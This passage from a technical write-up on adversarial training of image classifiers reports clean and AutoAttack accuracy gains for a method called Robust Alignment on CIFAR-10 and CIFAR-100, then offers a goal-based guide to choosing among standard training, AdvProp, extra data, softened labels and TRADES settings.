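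Robust Alignment's gains are small, but they are averaged over three runs. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53% and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.02% to 25.65%. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy barely changed (87.49% to 87.54%), while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.8 points. An older consistency method had already reached 83.42% and 47.72% with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the newest ideas account for only part of the improvement.

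### Choosing by goal

- **Only clean accuracy matters.** Use standard training, and try AdvProp if the network is large and the extra computation is affordable. Clean fine-tuning makes sense for someone who already has an adversarially trained network. Assume that neither leaves useful robustness.
- **Attacks will be smaller than the training budget.** Retrain at the budget that is actually expected.
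- **Robustness at the full budget must stay.** Add real or synthetic images first, then try softened labels from a standard network. Robust Alignment is worth considering if a point or so justifies the more complicated training.
- **Some robustness is expendable.** Lower β in TRADES or reduce the training budget, and choose the balance on validation images.

Whenever robustness matters, run AutoAttack before and after the change.
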